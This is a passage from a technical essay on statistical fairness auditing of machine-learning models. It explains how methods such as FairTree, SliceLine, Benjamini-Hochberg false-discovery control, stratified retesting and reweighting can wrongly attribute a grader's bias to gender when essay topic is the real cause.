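The first part raises the score of slices with a high loss, and the second part lowers the score of small slices. The user sets the weight α between 0 and 1, and SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that have positive scores and are not too small. Unlike SliceFinder, it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices.

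Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine at α = 0.6, the default in that comparison, and at α = 0.9. At the default setting, SliceLine detected nothing in any of the simulated scenarios. This is because, at α = 0.6, the formula gives a slice containing half the cases a positive score only if its loss is at least 67% above average, compared with 11% at α = 0.9. α sets the trade-off between loss and slice size, so the loss a slice needs depends on how many cases it contains. Debelak's description of α as a threshold on effect size is therefore inaccurate.

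### The confounding simulation

The running example is modeled on Debelak's "confounding" scenario and uses the same 70% shares and 0.3-point penalty on one topic. Debelak's scenario has 600 essays and three covariates: gender, topic, and another variable with three categories. Debelak generated 200 such data sets and ran each method on all of them.

The detection rate here is the same thing as power, and the correct detection rate is the share of audits that identified topic. The difference between them is the share that named a wrong variable:

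| Method | Detection | Correct detection | Wrong variable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairTree, fluctuation test | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| FairTree, permutation test | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| SliceLine, α = 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The fluctuation test had by far the lowest precision, but it also identified topic in more audits than either of the other methods. Precision doesn't count audits in which a method flagged nothing, which happened in 45% of audits with the permutation test and 56% with SliceLine.

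The better method depends on how bad a wrong flag is compared with a missed bias. Out of 200 audits, the fluctuation test gave about 68 wrong flags and missed nothing, while the permutation test gave about 14 wrong flags and missed 90. The permutation test is therefore the better choice only if a wrong flag is at least 1.7 times as bad as a miss (90 extra misses against 54 fewer wrong flags). A school that would respond to a gender flag by adding points to every boy's score might well consider wrong flags that bad. A developer who treats the flag as a reason to look further would probably prefer the fluctuation test. SliceLine is hard to recommend in this scenario, because the permutation test found topic more often with about the same number of wrong flags.

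An audit that flags nothing is also easy to misread, because the output is the same whether there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods for clinical risk models, lists these explanations for a clean result.

Correlation accounts for most of the fluctuation test's errors here. In Debelak's single-cause scenario, there are 500 cases and six covariates, and only a binary covariate is related to the errors, with a difference of 0.25 points:

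| Method | Detection, single cause | Precision, single cause | Precision, confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairTree, fluctuation test | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| FairTree, permutation test | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| SliceLine, α = 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The permutation test shows the opposite pattern, with lower precision when there is a single cause than under confounding. One of the six covariates in the single-cause scenario is continuous, and the test tries every place to split it, which gives it many chances to find something by luck. It also scored poorly, at 0.37, in a scenario where the true cause was continuous. The confounding scenario has only categorical covariates, so this problem largely disappears. Low precision can therefore come from confounding or from chance findings on a continuous covariate, and an auditor can't tell which from the precision figure alone.

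### Why gender can beat topic

Debelak attributes the reduced precision to the inherent difficulty of telling a true cause from a correlated variable. That can't be the whole explanation, because topic predicts the errors better than gender does. A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that much of the reduction comes from testing topic on only half the essays.

Suppose a share p of the essays belongs to one group, and the group's mean error differs by d from that of the other essays. Compared with the overall average, the group's errors are off by (1 − p)d each. After all np of them, the running total has reached np(1 − p)d. Dividing by σ√n gives the expected peak:

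**peak ≈ √n × p(1 − p) × d / σ**

The paper does not state which topic the grader penalises or how the remaining 30% of each gender divide, so I assume that the penalised topic is A and that 15% of each gender choose C, as in the running example. The gender gap is then 0.165 points. I also assume that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 before rounding, as in most of Debelak's other scenarios. Rounding the predictions to whole scores and adding the topic penalty raises this to about 0.59.

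| Covariate | Essays in the test | p | d | Expected peak | p-value at that peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 600 | 0.50 | 0.165 | 1.71 | 0.006 |
| Topic, as FairTree tests it | 300 | 0.425 | 0.3 | 2.15 | 0.0002 |
| Topic, on all the essays | 600 | 0.425 | 0.3 | 3.04 | 0.00000002 |

On equal data, topic's peak is 1.33 higher than gender's. On half the data, that lead shrinks to 0.44, while each peak varies by chance by about 0.5 from one audit to the next. If the peaks are roughly normally distributed, gender would have the higher peak in about 21% of these audits, compared with fewer than 1% of audits using all the essays.

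The simulated figure was 34%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so 21% is too low. But the estimate depends on what share of girls and boys chose each topic, which the paper doesn't report. If only 10% of girls chose A, only 10% of boys chose B, and the rest chose C, about 32% of audits would name gender. A penalty on topic C would be hard to reconcile with the results, because boys and girls presumably chose C about equally often, which would leave almost no gender gap. Debelak has posted the simulation code, so anyone can settle this by rerunning the scenario and testing topic on all 600 essays.

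Two of the other scenarios fit the explanation. In one, topic had eight categories, two of them biased, and gender was unrelated to the errors. The fluctuation test found topic in 94% of those audits, so half the data was enough when no competing variable was correlated with topic. In the single-cause scenario, the true cause was binary and most of the competing variables had three or five categories, so FairTree used half the data to test those variables, not the true cause.

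Rasch trees handle unordered categories without the half-sample. Their test squares each category's total deviation, adjusts for the number of cases in the category, and adds up the results. Category order doesn't matter, so the test can use every case. Applied to the grader's errors under the same assumptions, it would give p-values of about 6 in a billion for topic and 6 in 10,000 for gender. This looks like an easy improvement, but the paper tests neither this nor any other remedy for the confounding scenario.

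More data makes the audit less likely to name the wrong variable, as long as topic has the higher expected peak. With 2,400 essays instead of 600, topic's lead doubles, and the audit names gender about 5% of the time instead of 21%. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) found a similar improvement in simulations of another tree-based audit, which identified the true source of unfairness more often as the sample size and the severity of the bias increased.

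If gender and topic are correlated strongly enough, however, a larger sample makes FairTree more likely to wrongly split on gender first. This happens when 42.5% of all students still choose topic A but the shares of boys and girls who choose it differ by more than 69 points, for instance 80% of boys and 5% of girls. Gender on the full sample then has a higher expected peak than topic on half of it.

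### Why the other methods name gender less often

The permutation test and SliceLine named a wrong variable in only 7% and 6% of audits. These rates are low because both methods use squared errors, which a penalty of 0.3 points barely changes, not because they are better at telling gender from topic. Under the assumptions above, the mean squared error is about 0.42 on topic A and 0.33 on the other topics, a small difference compared with the variation from essay to essay.

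The same rough calculation shows how strong each variable's signal is and how strong it must be for the method to flag it:

| Method | Topic: expected signal | Topic: needed | Gender: expected signal | Gender: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation test (peak) | 2.15 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Permutation test (standard errors) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| SliceLine, α = 0.9 (loss above average) | 15.5% | 15.0% | 7% | 11% |

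Gender's expected signal is strong enough for a flag only in the fluctuation test. In the other two methods, even topic's expected signal is close to the threshold for a flag, which is roughly consistent with detection rates of 0.55 and 0.44. These methods rarely flag gender because they miss weak effects, which is also why they miss topic about half the time.

Another of Debelak's simulations gave similar results. When two groups differed only in their mean error, the fluctuation test correctly classified the problem as bias in 89% of cases and the permutation test in 47%. When the groups differed only in how much their errors varied, the permutation test was correct in 93% of cases and the fluctuation test in 83%.

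### After the first split

If FairTree splits on topic first, it puts the essays on A in one part and those on B and C in the other. Within each part, boys and girls have the same mean error, so FairTree can flag gender only by chance.

If FairTree splits on gender first, topic still matters in both groups, because boys and girls both lose 0.3 points on topic A. With enough essays, FairTree will then split both groups by topic and report both variables. Whether gender appears in the report therefore depends on which variable FairTree splits on first.

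With 600 essays, FairTree may not make the second split. Each gender has only about 300 essays, and FairTree again tests topic on half of them. By the formula, topic's expected peak is about 1.3 among the boys and 0.8 among the girls, both below the 1.358 threshold even without a Bonferroni correction. FairTree may therefore report gender alone, or it may find topic among the boys, where the signal is stronger, and miss it among the girls.

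That last result would be especially misleading. In another of Debelak's scenarios, the grader penalises only boys who write on one topic, and a tree that splits on gender and then splits the boys by topic describes this correctly. But the same tree could come from a grader that penalises everyone on topic A. In that second case, an auditor who trusted the tree would correct only the boys' scores. Retesting gender among essays on the same topic would reveal the mistake.

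Methods that build trees one variable at a time share this weakness. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) studied it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees. The algorithm chooses each tree's first split by evaluating every variable on its own, and only later splits depend on the variables already chosen in the same branch.

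In one simulation, the outcome depended on six of twelve variables. One of the other six had no effect of its own but had a correlation of 0.9 with three variables whose coefficients were 5, 5 and 2. When the algorithm had several candidates to choose from, it picked this variable for the first split more often than it picked uncorrelated variables with coefficients of −5. The omitted-variable formula explains why: on its own, the variable appears to have a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, about twice the size of a real effect of 5. Its advantage over the uncorrelated variables shrank in later splits but did not vanish.

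FairTree chooses splits by p-value, but this does not solve the problem. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* compared a forest that used p-values with one that used a traditional splitting rule. Both picked correlated variables more often at the first split when they had several candidate variables to choose from.

Whether it is an error to flag a variable that is only correlated with the biased covariate depends on what the user wants to know. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about random forests, calls a high ranking for such a variable "not outright wrong", because a variable can be important on its own without being important given the others. Similarly, a first split on gender correctly reports a marginal disparity, but readers may read more into it because the tree presents its first split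 as the main finding.

### A possible case in census data

False attribution is harder to establish in real data because the true source of a model's errors is usually unknown. The SliceFinder paper contains a plausible example. Chung and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was higher for men than for women, with an effect size of 0.28 standard deviations. Chung and colleagues called this "a signal for discriminatory model behavior" because sex is a sensitive feature.

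The model also did worse on married people, by a larger margin (an effect size of 0.58). The data contain 12,463 husbands among roughly 20,000 men and 1,406 wives among roughly 10,000 women. About 62% of the men and 14% of the women were therefore married, a difference of 48 percentage points. If only marriage affected the model's performance, the expected effect size for sex would be about 0.58 × 0.48 = 0.28, which matches the observed value.

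This calculation is rough because the two effect sizes use slightly different standard deviations, but the results for wives support it. Their effect size was 0.46 even though the comparison group included all the husbands, so the model probably did about as badly on married women as on married men. Confirming that marriage explains the gap would require comparing men with women among married people and again among unmarried people.

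SliceFinder's output depends on its settings. Chung and colleagues listed the worst slices using an effect-size threshold of 0.4, which excludes men and keeps married people. With a threshold of 0.25, both would qualify, and men would rank above married people because there are more men, although the effect for men is half as large. When SliceFinder searched with a decision tree instead, it split on marital status first, and none of the five worst slices involved sex. Chung and colleagues consider this a drawback of trees, since an early split on one feature can hide others, but it helps with attribution if the first split is right.

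To illustrate FairTree, Debelak trained a new model on the same census data and added two faults: a constant error of 0.35 for everyone under 25, and random noise for everyone working more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree flagged age and working hours, and neither flagged a randomly shuffled control variable. When Debelak grouped age and hours into ten-year and ten-hour bins, FairTree put the age break at 35 instead of 25. On the same binned data, SliceLine missed both faults and returned men as a problem slice.

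Debelak attributed this to an error the model already had, unrelated to the deliberate faults. That explanation fits the earlier results, and marriage might be the cause here too. The illustration doesn't show whether FairTree would have made the same choice, because the covariates included neither sex nor marital status.

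## Why controlling false discoveries does not prevent false attribution

A flag on boys can be wrong because the gap between boys and girls is a fluke of the sample, or because the gap is real but comes from the essay topic. Several fairness audits use statistical procedures that limit how many of their flags are flukes. These procedures do not prevent false attribution, because they count a real gap as a true discovery whatever its source.

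Chance false flags are a serious problem when an audit compares many groups. Suppose an auditor tests 20 separate groups that the model treats alike, with a 5% chance of a false flag on each. The chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, warns that some pair of subgroups will show a large gap from sampling noise alone. It therefore tests every pair and applies a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false flag.

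### Limiting the share of flukes

With many groups, a correction that strict can hide real gaps. A common alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of an audit's flags that are false:

**false discovery rate = expected value of (false flags / all flags)**

An audit with no flags counts as zero. The standard way to control this rate is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

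1. Compute a p-value for each of the *m* groups and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with *k*/*m* × α, where α is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.
3. Find the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flag it along with every group above it in the list.

Here is an imaginary audit of the essay grader with five groups and α = 10%:

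| Group | p-value | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 0.001 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Second-language writers | 0.012 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Students under 15 | 0.065 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Students with a disability | 0.070 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Rural students | 0.600 | 0.10 | No |

The under-15s miss their own threshold, but the procedure flags them because a group further down the list meets its threshold. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would flag only groups with a p-value of 0.02 or less, which are the first two.

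The 10% false discovery rate is an average over many audits. A single audit with four flags could have anywhere from zero to four false ones. A flag is "false" here if the null hypothesis is true for that group, so what the guarantee means depends on how the null hypothesis is defined.

### The flag on boys is a true discovery

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define a group's disparity as its average loss minus a target. The loss can be almost any measure of error, and the target is usually the average loss for the whole population. Their null hypothesis is that the disparity is no larger than a tolerance chosen by the auditor. They resample the cases to estimate how much the disparity varies by chance, and compute a p-value from how far the observed disparity exceeds the tolerance relative to that variation. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg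 procedure to the p-values.

They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the target is known and either the groups do not overlap or the loss is a yes-or-no measure. They expect it to work more widely, and in 1,000 trials on census data the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit. In those trials, they counted a flag as false if the group's error rate in the full held-out data did not exceed the threshold, without considering what caused the errors.

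For the essay grader, let the loss be the number of points the grader wrongly takes off. With equal numbers of boys and girls, the average student loses 0.1275 points. Suppose the school tolerates a disparity of 0.05:

| Group | Average loss | Disparity | Above tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 0.21 | 0.0825 | Yes |
| Girls | 0.045 | −0.0825 | No |
| Everyone on topic A | 0.30 | 0.1725 | Yes |
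| Boys on topic A | 0.30 | 0.1725 | Yes |
| Girls on topic A | 0.30 | 0.1725 | Yes |
| Boys on topics B and C | 0 | −0.1275 | No |

The null hypothesis is false for boys, so flagging them counts as a true discovery. If the grader's errors on any one topic have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an audit of 2,400 essays would give boys a p-value of about 0.001, as in the earlier table.

An audit method that always flagged boys and never topic would have a false discovery rate of zero, even though its precision would also be zero. Similarly, when FairTree flagged gender instead of topic in Debelak's simulation, the gap it found was real, so the result would not have counted as a false discovery.

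A higher tolerance can prevent the false attribution, but only by luck. At a tolerance of 0.1 points, the audit would flag topic A but not boys, because the boys' average includes essays on topics that the grader scores correctly. But a grader that ignored topic and took 0.165 points off every boy's essay would also give boys a disparity of 0.0825, so the audit would miss a real bias against them.

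Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, using data on 6,781 defendants. They looked for groups, defined by race, sex and age, whose false positive rates were more than 5 percentage points above average, controlling the false discovery rate at 10%. A false positive is a person whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years. They traced the disparity among African-American defendants to the younger ones, and also flagged nearly every subgroup of under-25s. They concluded that the problem affects young defendants more generally.

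Age and prior offences, which Plečko and Bareinboim include in their analysis of COMPAS, could account for part of the racial gap. We cannot tell from the flags how much, because each test compares a group with the average defendant rather than with similar defendants of another race.

### Better statistics, same null hypothesis

Two papers from 2026 replace the resampling with empirical likelihood. This method gives every case in the sample a weight and measures how unequal the weights must be for the group's weighted disparity to match a hypothetical value. If the match requires very unequal weights, the data are strong evidence against that value.

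*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that empirical likelihood measured uncertainty more accurately than resampling. In one simulation with two groups and 2,000 cases, its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for resampling. The method also controls a "false flagging rate", which has the same formula as the false discovery rate. The null hypothesis for finding disadvantaged groups is again that a group's own disparity is within a tolerance, so flagging boys would again be correct.

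They claim more for a flag than their test can show. They write that a flagging audit isolates groups "experiencing disparate treatment", the legal term for decisions based on the attribute itself. The essay grader treats boys and girls alike on every topic, yet their test would flag boys. They also summarise their COMPAS results as a higher "positive prediction rate" for Black men under 25, although they tested the share of high-risk predictions that were correct.

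The October paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), separates two uses of an audit. Formal certification needs strong protection against false flags, while early screening can accept more of them to miss fewer violations. In one simulation with 26 groups, half exceeded the tolerance by 0.25. The certification method found 18.5% of the violating groups, with a false flagging rate of 4.4%. The most sensitive screening method found 57.7%, with a rate of 15.5%. This choice of method helps an auditor balance false flags caused by chance against missed gaps, but it doesn't help identify which attribute causes a gap, because in either use a gap that comes from the topic is a violation the auditor wants to detect.

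In the October paper's COMPAS results, high-risk ratings were correct more often for Black men under 25 than for white defendants, by at least 7.95 percentage points at the 90% level. For men under 25 of all races, the corresponding lower bound was 6.55 points, so age and sex may account for much of the disparity for young Black men. But the all-races group includes those same men, and the difference between two lower bounds is not an estimate of what race contributes.

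### What shuffling within outcomes holds fixed

*KAISEN* uses a test that looks more like a comparison of similar people. It stratifies patients by disease status and simulated cohort, then runs a permutation test like FairTree's, but compares error rates and shuffles the group labels only within each stratum. It then applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%.

The stratification holds the outcome and the cohort fixed, and the audit tests each disease separately. This prevents the audit from flagging a group merely because it has more sick people. The stratification does not control for disease severity, laboratory values or any of the other personal attributes. If one group's cases are milder and harder to detect, the model will miss more of them, and the test can flag the group.

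The equivalent test for the essay grader would shuffle the labels "boy" and "girl" among essays that deserve the same score. If topic choice is unrelated to the score an essay deserves, boys would still have written most of the topic A essays in each stratum. Shuffling would spread those essays evenly between the groups, so the real gap would be larger than the gaps after shuffling, and the test would flag gender.

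The simulated patients in *KAISEN* have 15 attributes, many of them linked through a hidden socioeconomic factor. Race shifts the average of this factor, income and education derive from it, and insurance depends on it and on age. The model the researchers audited saw none of the 15 attributes, so disparities could enter only through clinical data correlated with them. Even so, the audit flagged 194 of the 240 combinations of disease and attribute. A selection shows how the flags fell:

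| Attribute | Average gap in error rates | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Diseases with a flag, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.511 | 12 | 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 11 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0 |

With a false discovery rate of 5%, we would expect no more than about 10 of the 194 flags to be flukes. But the other 184 need not reflect separate problems, because a single problem connected with socioeconomic status could produce flags on several attributes.

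Group size also affects which attributes the audit flags. Race had a larger gap than food security but fewer flags, because the smallest racial group contained only about nine patients with the disease. Age had a larger gap than disability but no flags. An auditor who used the number of flags to measure importance would rank these attributes wrongly.

The researchers do not claim that their flags identify causes. They have a separate diagnostic for that, which replaces suspect columns of clinical data with values typical of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It could find the source only when someone already suspected the right columns. Given those columns and only one fault at a time, it classified all 144 cases correctly. Given unrelated columns, it missed the model's fault in all 48 cases, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity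 to noisy outcome labels in the other 12.

### A search that has no access to the topic

The biased covariate may be missing from the auditor's data. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an auditor who sees people's protected attributes, their true outcomes and the model's decisions, but not their unprotected attributes, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. The auditor may not know that these unprotected attributes exist.

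Searching combinations of protected attributes can find bias that auditing each attribute separately misses. Kearns and colleagues imagine a model that accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the model accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so separate audits of race and gender find no disparity. An audit of their combinations finds that the model rejects every Black woman and every white man.

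Their auditor reports a subgroup as a "certificate" of unfairness if the subgroup's share of the population, multiplied by its gap from the overall rate, exceeds a limit. Consider a harsher essay grader that fails every essay on topic A and passes all the others. It fails 70% of boys and 42.5% of all students. Boys are half the population, so the product is 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.1375. With a limit of 0.1, boys are a valid certificate. The topic cannot appear in any certificate because the auditor's data has no column for it.

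Kearns and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, finding such a subgroup is as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes. Guessing that boys fail and girls pass is right for 77.5% of essays in the example, compared with 57.5% for guessing that everyone passes. Gender predicts the decision only because it predicts the topic. With more protected attributes to combine, the search would tend to find the combination that best predicts the topic.

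In their experiments on crime data, Kearns and colleagues used 18 protected attributes and defined subgroups by whether a weighted sum of them passed a cutoff. Such a subgroup could closely track an unrecorded variable even though its definition mentioned only protected attributes. They limit how complex a subgroup can be, since otherwise an auditor could define one as the people the model got wrong. This limit guards against chance findings, but a simple subgroup such as "boys" can still be a proxy for the topic.

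### The case for these methods

The defence of all these methods is that they are designed to find groups that fare worse, and they do. Cherian and Candès say they want to flag "subpopulations that suffer harmful performance disparities", which accurately describes boys in the essay example. If nobody recorded the topic, the flag on boys may be the only sign that the grader is faulty.

This is a good defence of the methods, and it is hard to fault Kearns and colleagues' auditor for omitting a variable that was never available. But none of the tests measured whether the grader responds to gender itself.

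*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses separate tests for the two problems. SAFT checks whether a disparity is larger than sampling error can explain, including in small groups. Condor checks whether a ranking still depends on protected attributes after accounting for task-relevant features.

Cherian and Candès's definition of disparity allows a similar check. An auditor could compare the average loss for boys who wrote on topic A with the average loss for all essays on topic A, used as the target. The disparity would be zero, so flagging these boys would be a false discovery, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would limit such flags. But the auditor would need to have recorded each essay's topic and thought to compare essays on the same topic.

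## Adjusting for the covariate: strata, weights, regression and conditional tests

When an audit flags gender, the simplest way to check whether topic is responsible is to compare boys and girls who wrote on the same topic. This is one form of adjustment, which means comparing groups after making their covariate values alike. An auditor can also weight the essays, fit a regression or rebalance the test set, as researchers have done with chest X-rays. Each method makes false attribution less likely but leaves less usable data than the unadjusted comparison.

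### Retesting gender within topics

Suppose the audit covers 600 essays, half of them by boys, with the same topic shares as before:

| | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Whole sample, topic ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by boys | 210 | 45 | 45 | 300 |
| Essays by girls | 45 | 210 | 45 | 300 |
| Expected gap, boys minus girls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.165 |
| Effective sample | 37.1 | 37.1 | 22.5 | 150 |

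The last row comes from the variance of a difference between two means. If *n*₁ boys and *n*₀ girls wrote on a topic, and their errors have standard deviation σ, the variance of the gap is σ²(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀). This equals σ² divided by

**effective sample = *n*₁ × *n*₀ / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)**

An uneven split between groups makes comparing them less precise. Girls wrote only 45 of the 255 essays on Topic A, so comparing boys and girls on that topic is no more precise than it would be with 148 essays split evenly between them.

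To get one adjusted gap, the auditor averages the three topic gaps, weighting each by its effective sample. A regression with one term for gender and one for each topic gives the same answer. The combined effective sample is 37.1 + 37.1 + 22.5, or about 97, compared with 150 when the auditor ignores topic.

In Debelak's simulation, rounding scores to whole numbers gives the errors on any one topic a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, a little more than the 0.5 assumed in the first table of sample sizes. With that value:

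| | Ignoring topic | Within topics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap when the grader penalises only topic A | −0.165 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Chance of flagging gender when the grader penalises only topic A | 93% | 5% |
| Chance of flagging gender when the grader takes 0.165 points off every boy and ignores topic | 94% | 81% |

Adjustment nearly eliminates the false attribution, but the audit then misses a real gender bias 19% of the time instead of 6%. That seems worthwhile. Restoring the original standard error would take about 890 essays instead of 600. The loss of precision grows steeply with the correlation, though. If 90% of boys chose A, 90% of girls chose B and the rest divided evenly among the other topics, the effective sample would be only 36 essays.

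The auditor should also run the reverse test, comparing topic A with the other topics among boys and then among girls. The expected gap is −0.3 points with a standard error of 0.057, so this test would almost certainly flag topic. If the gender gap vanishes within topics and the topic gap persists within each gender, the two results together are much better evidence about the source of the bias than either alone.

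Retesting would have caught most of FairTree's mistakes in the confounding simulation. The fluctuation test flagged a wrong variable in about 68 of 200 audits. Retesting on fresh essays at the 5% level would confirm only three or four of those flags by chance. Retesting on the same essays would confirm somewhat more, because the chance variation that helped gender rank above topic is still in the data.

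### The exam designers' version

Exam designers have made this kind of comparison for decades, usually with the Mantel-Haenszel method. They sort test takers into bands of similar ability and compare how often two groups answer a question correctly within each band. If women do worse on a question than men of the same ability, subject experts decide whether to revise or drop it. *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023) adapts this method to algorithms.

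The method needs a yes-or-no result, so call an essay "underrated" if its machine score is lower than its human score. Suppose the grader underrates 40% of the essays on topic A and 20% of the others:

| | Boys, underrated | Boys, not underrated | Girls, underrated | Girls, not underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 84 | 126 | 18 | 27 |
| Topic B | 9 | 36 | 42 | 168 |
| Topic C | 9 | 36 | 9 | 36 |
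| All | 102 | 198 | 69 | 231 |

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts in a row and *n* is their total, the Mantel-Haenszel common odds ratio is

**(sum of *a* × *d* / *n* over the topics) / (sum of *b* × *c* / *n* over the topics)**

Here both sums are 18.4, so the ratio is 1, meaning that on any given topic a boy's odds of being underrated are the same as a girl's. The bottom row alone gives an odds ratio of 1.72. The corresponding significance test has a threshold of 3.84, and its statistic falls from 8.4 to almost zero when the test adjusts for topic.

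Exam designers hold ability fixed. That would not help here, because boys and girls of equal ability still choose different topics. Suk and Han replace ability with a "fair" attribute, a variable that is valid and justifiable as a basis for the decision. In their running example, an algorithm advises teachers on whether a pupil should repeat a year, and the fair attribute might be academic progress.

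Essay topic doesn't meet that definition, since no essay deserves a lower score for being on topic A. An auditor may still adjust for topic to find the source of the gap. But a gap of zero after adjustment may indicate a fair grader only if the variable adjusted for is itself fair.

A common odds ratio can also hide biases that cancel out. If the grader underrated boys on topic A and overrated them by the same amount on topic B, the combined figure would be close to 1. Suk and Han distinguish a disparity that is the same at every level of the fair attribute, which they call uniform, from one that varies. To detect a varying disparity, they fit a logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no results) with a term for the interaction between group and attribute. With only three topics, an auditor can look at the gap on each one, though the standard errors for these separate gaps are 0.09 points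 for A and B and 0.12 for C.

The method can also be applied to AI models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) treats models as the test takers and the questions in a safety benchmark as the exam, and tests whether one group of models passes a question more often than another group in the same ability band. It uses only three bands, so models in the same band can still differ in ability, and this coarse adjustment may leave some of the original difference in place.

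### Which variable to hold fixed

For the essay grader, the auditor holds topic fixed because we know topic is the cause. In a real audit, the right variable to hold fixed depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when each variable explains a performance gap, starting from models that make the best possible use of their data.

Even those models can perform unequally across groups. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Some patients have a 10% risk and the others a 40% risk, and the records contain nothing that would predict more precisely who will return. The most accurate prediction for everyone is "won't return", which is right for 90% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of one group and 20% of another are low-risk, the model will be 84% accurate for the first group and 66% for the second. No model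 with the same information could be more accurate for the second group, so the only way to equalise accuracy would be to lower it for the first.

In this example, the groups differ only in their mix of covariates, and comparing patients with the same recorded risk factors would remove the gap. In other cases the auditor has to hold something else fixed:

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap if the model doesn't use group membership | What explains the gap if the model makes the best use of group membership |
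|---|---|---|
| Different mix of covariates, but the outcome depends on them in the same way | The covariates | The covariates, or the model's score |
| Different outcome rates, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of covariates | The outcome | The model's score |
| Anything else they considered | Neither the covariates nor the outcome | The model's score |

The second row might describe a disease that is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. An auditor should then compare the two groups separately among sick people and among healthy people. If the disease also causes different symptoms in the two groups, the third row applies, and neither comparison will remove the gap for a model that ignores group membership.

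The model's score can explain a gap only when the model is as good as its data allow. When such a model gives people a 40% risk, 40% of them will have the outcome in every group, so any difference in performance between groups must come from how many people in each group receive each score. A real model is never quite that good, so the score is worth testing as an explanation but is not a reliable one.

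A group gap that remains after adjusting for the covariates does not always mean the model is biased. The outcome itself may depend on the covariates differently in the two groups, perhaps because of an unrecorded variable.

### Weights instead of strata

Splitting the data works for three topics but not for many covariates. Ten yes-or-no covariates produce 1,024 strata, more than one for each of the 600 essays. Pfohl and colleagues weight the cases instead. For the essay grader, their method has three steps:

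1. Estimate the probability that a boy wrote each essay, given its topic. This is 82% for topic A, 18% for B and 50% for C.
2. Average the grader's error over all 600 essays, by boys and girls alike, weighting each essay by that probability.
3. Subtract the result from the boys' actual mean error.

The weights make the 255 essays on A count as 210, the 255 on B as 45 and the 90 on C as 45, which matches the boys' mix of topics. The weighted mean error is −0.21, the same as the boys' actual mean, so the difference is zero. Without the weights, the boys' mean error would be 0.0825 points below the mean for all essays. When there are many covariates, the auditor trains a second model to estimate the probabilities in step 1.

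These weights cannot exceed 1. The more common method, which divides by the probability instead of multiplying by it, can produce very large weights. If girls wrote one in a hundred of the essays on a topic, each of their essays would count 100 times, and the result could depend on a handful of students.

The safer weights understate the bias because they compare the boys' essays with an average that includes those same essays. If the grader took 0.165 points off every boy's essay, the adjusted difference would be only 0.053 points. An auditor can test whether the adjusted difference is zero, but shouldn't report it as the size of the bias. The difference also shrinks towards zero as each topic becomes all-male or all-female, whatever the grader does.

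Pfohl and colleagues first checked their table against simulated data, with 20,000 test cases for each way the groups could differ, and the results generally matched it. For models without group membership, adjusting for the covariates removed the gaps only when the groups differed just in their covariate mix, or when they barely overlapped.

They then trained models on census survey records from California and compared six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using about 950,000 records. The other was to predict whether someone under 66 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, using about 730,000. Outcome rates differed widely between groups in both tasks. In the first data set, 50% of white and 20% of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000. In the second, 51% of Black and 29% of Asian people had public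 insurance.

In the income task, covariates such as occupation, education and hours worked explained much of the difference in performance between each group and the whole population. Adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the covariates generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

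An auditor who found a racial gap in the income model would thus have some reason to suspect the covariate mix, but the same suspicion about the insurance model would be mostly wrong. Neither result identifies a cause, because nobody knows the causal structure behind these records. The results do show that auditors can test whether other differences between the groups explain a gap, and that this explanation sometimes fails.

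### A bad model can pass an adjusted test

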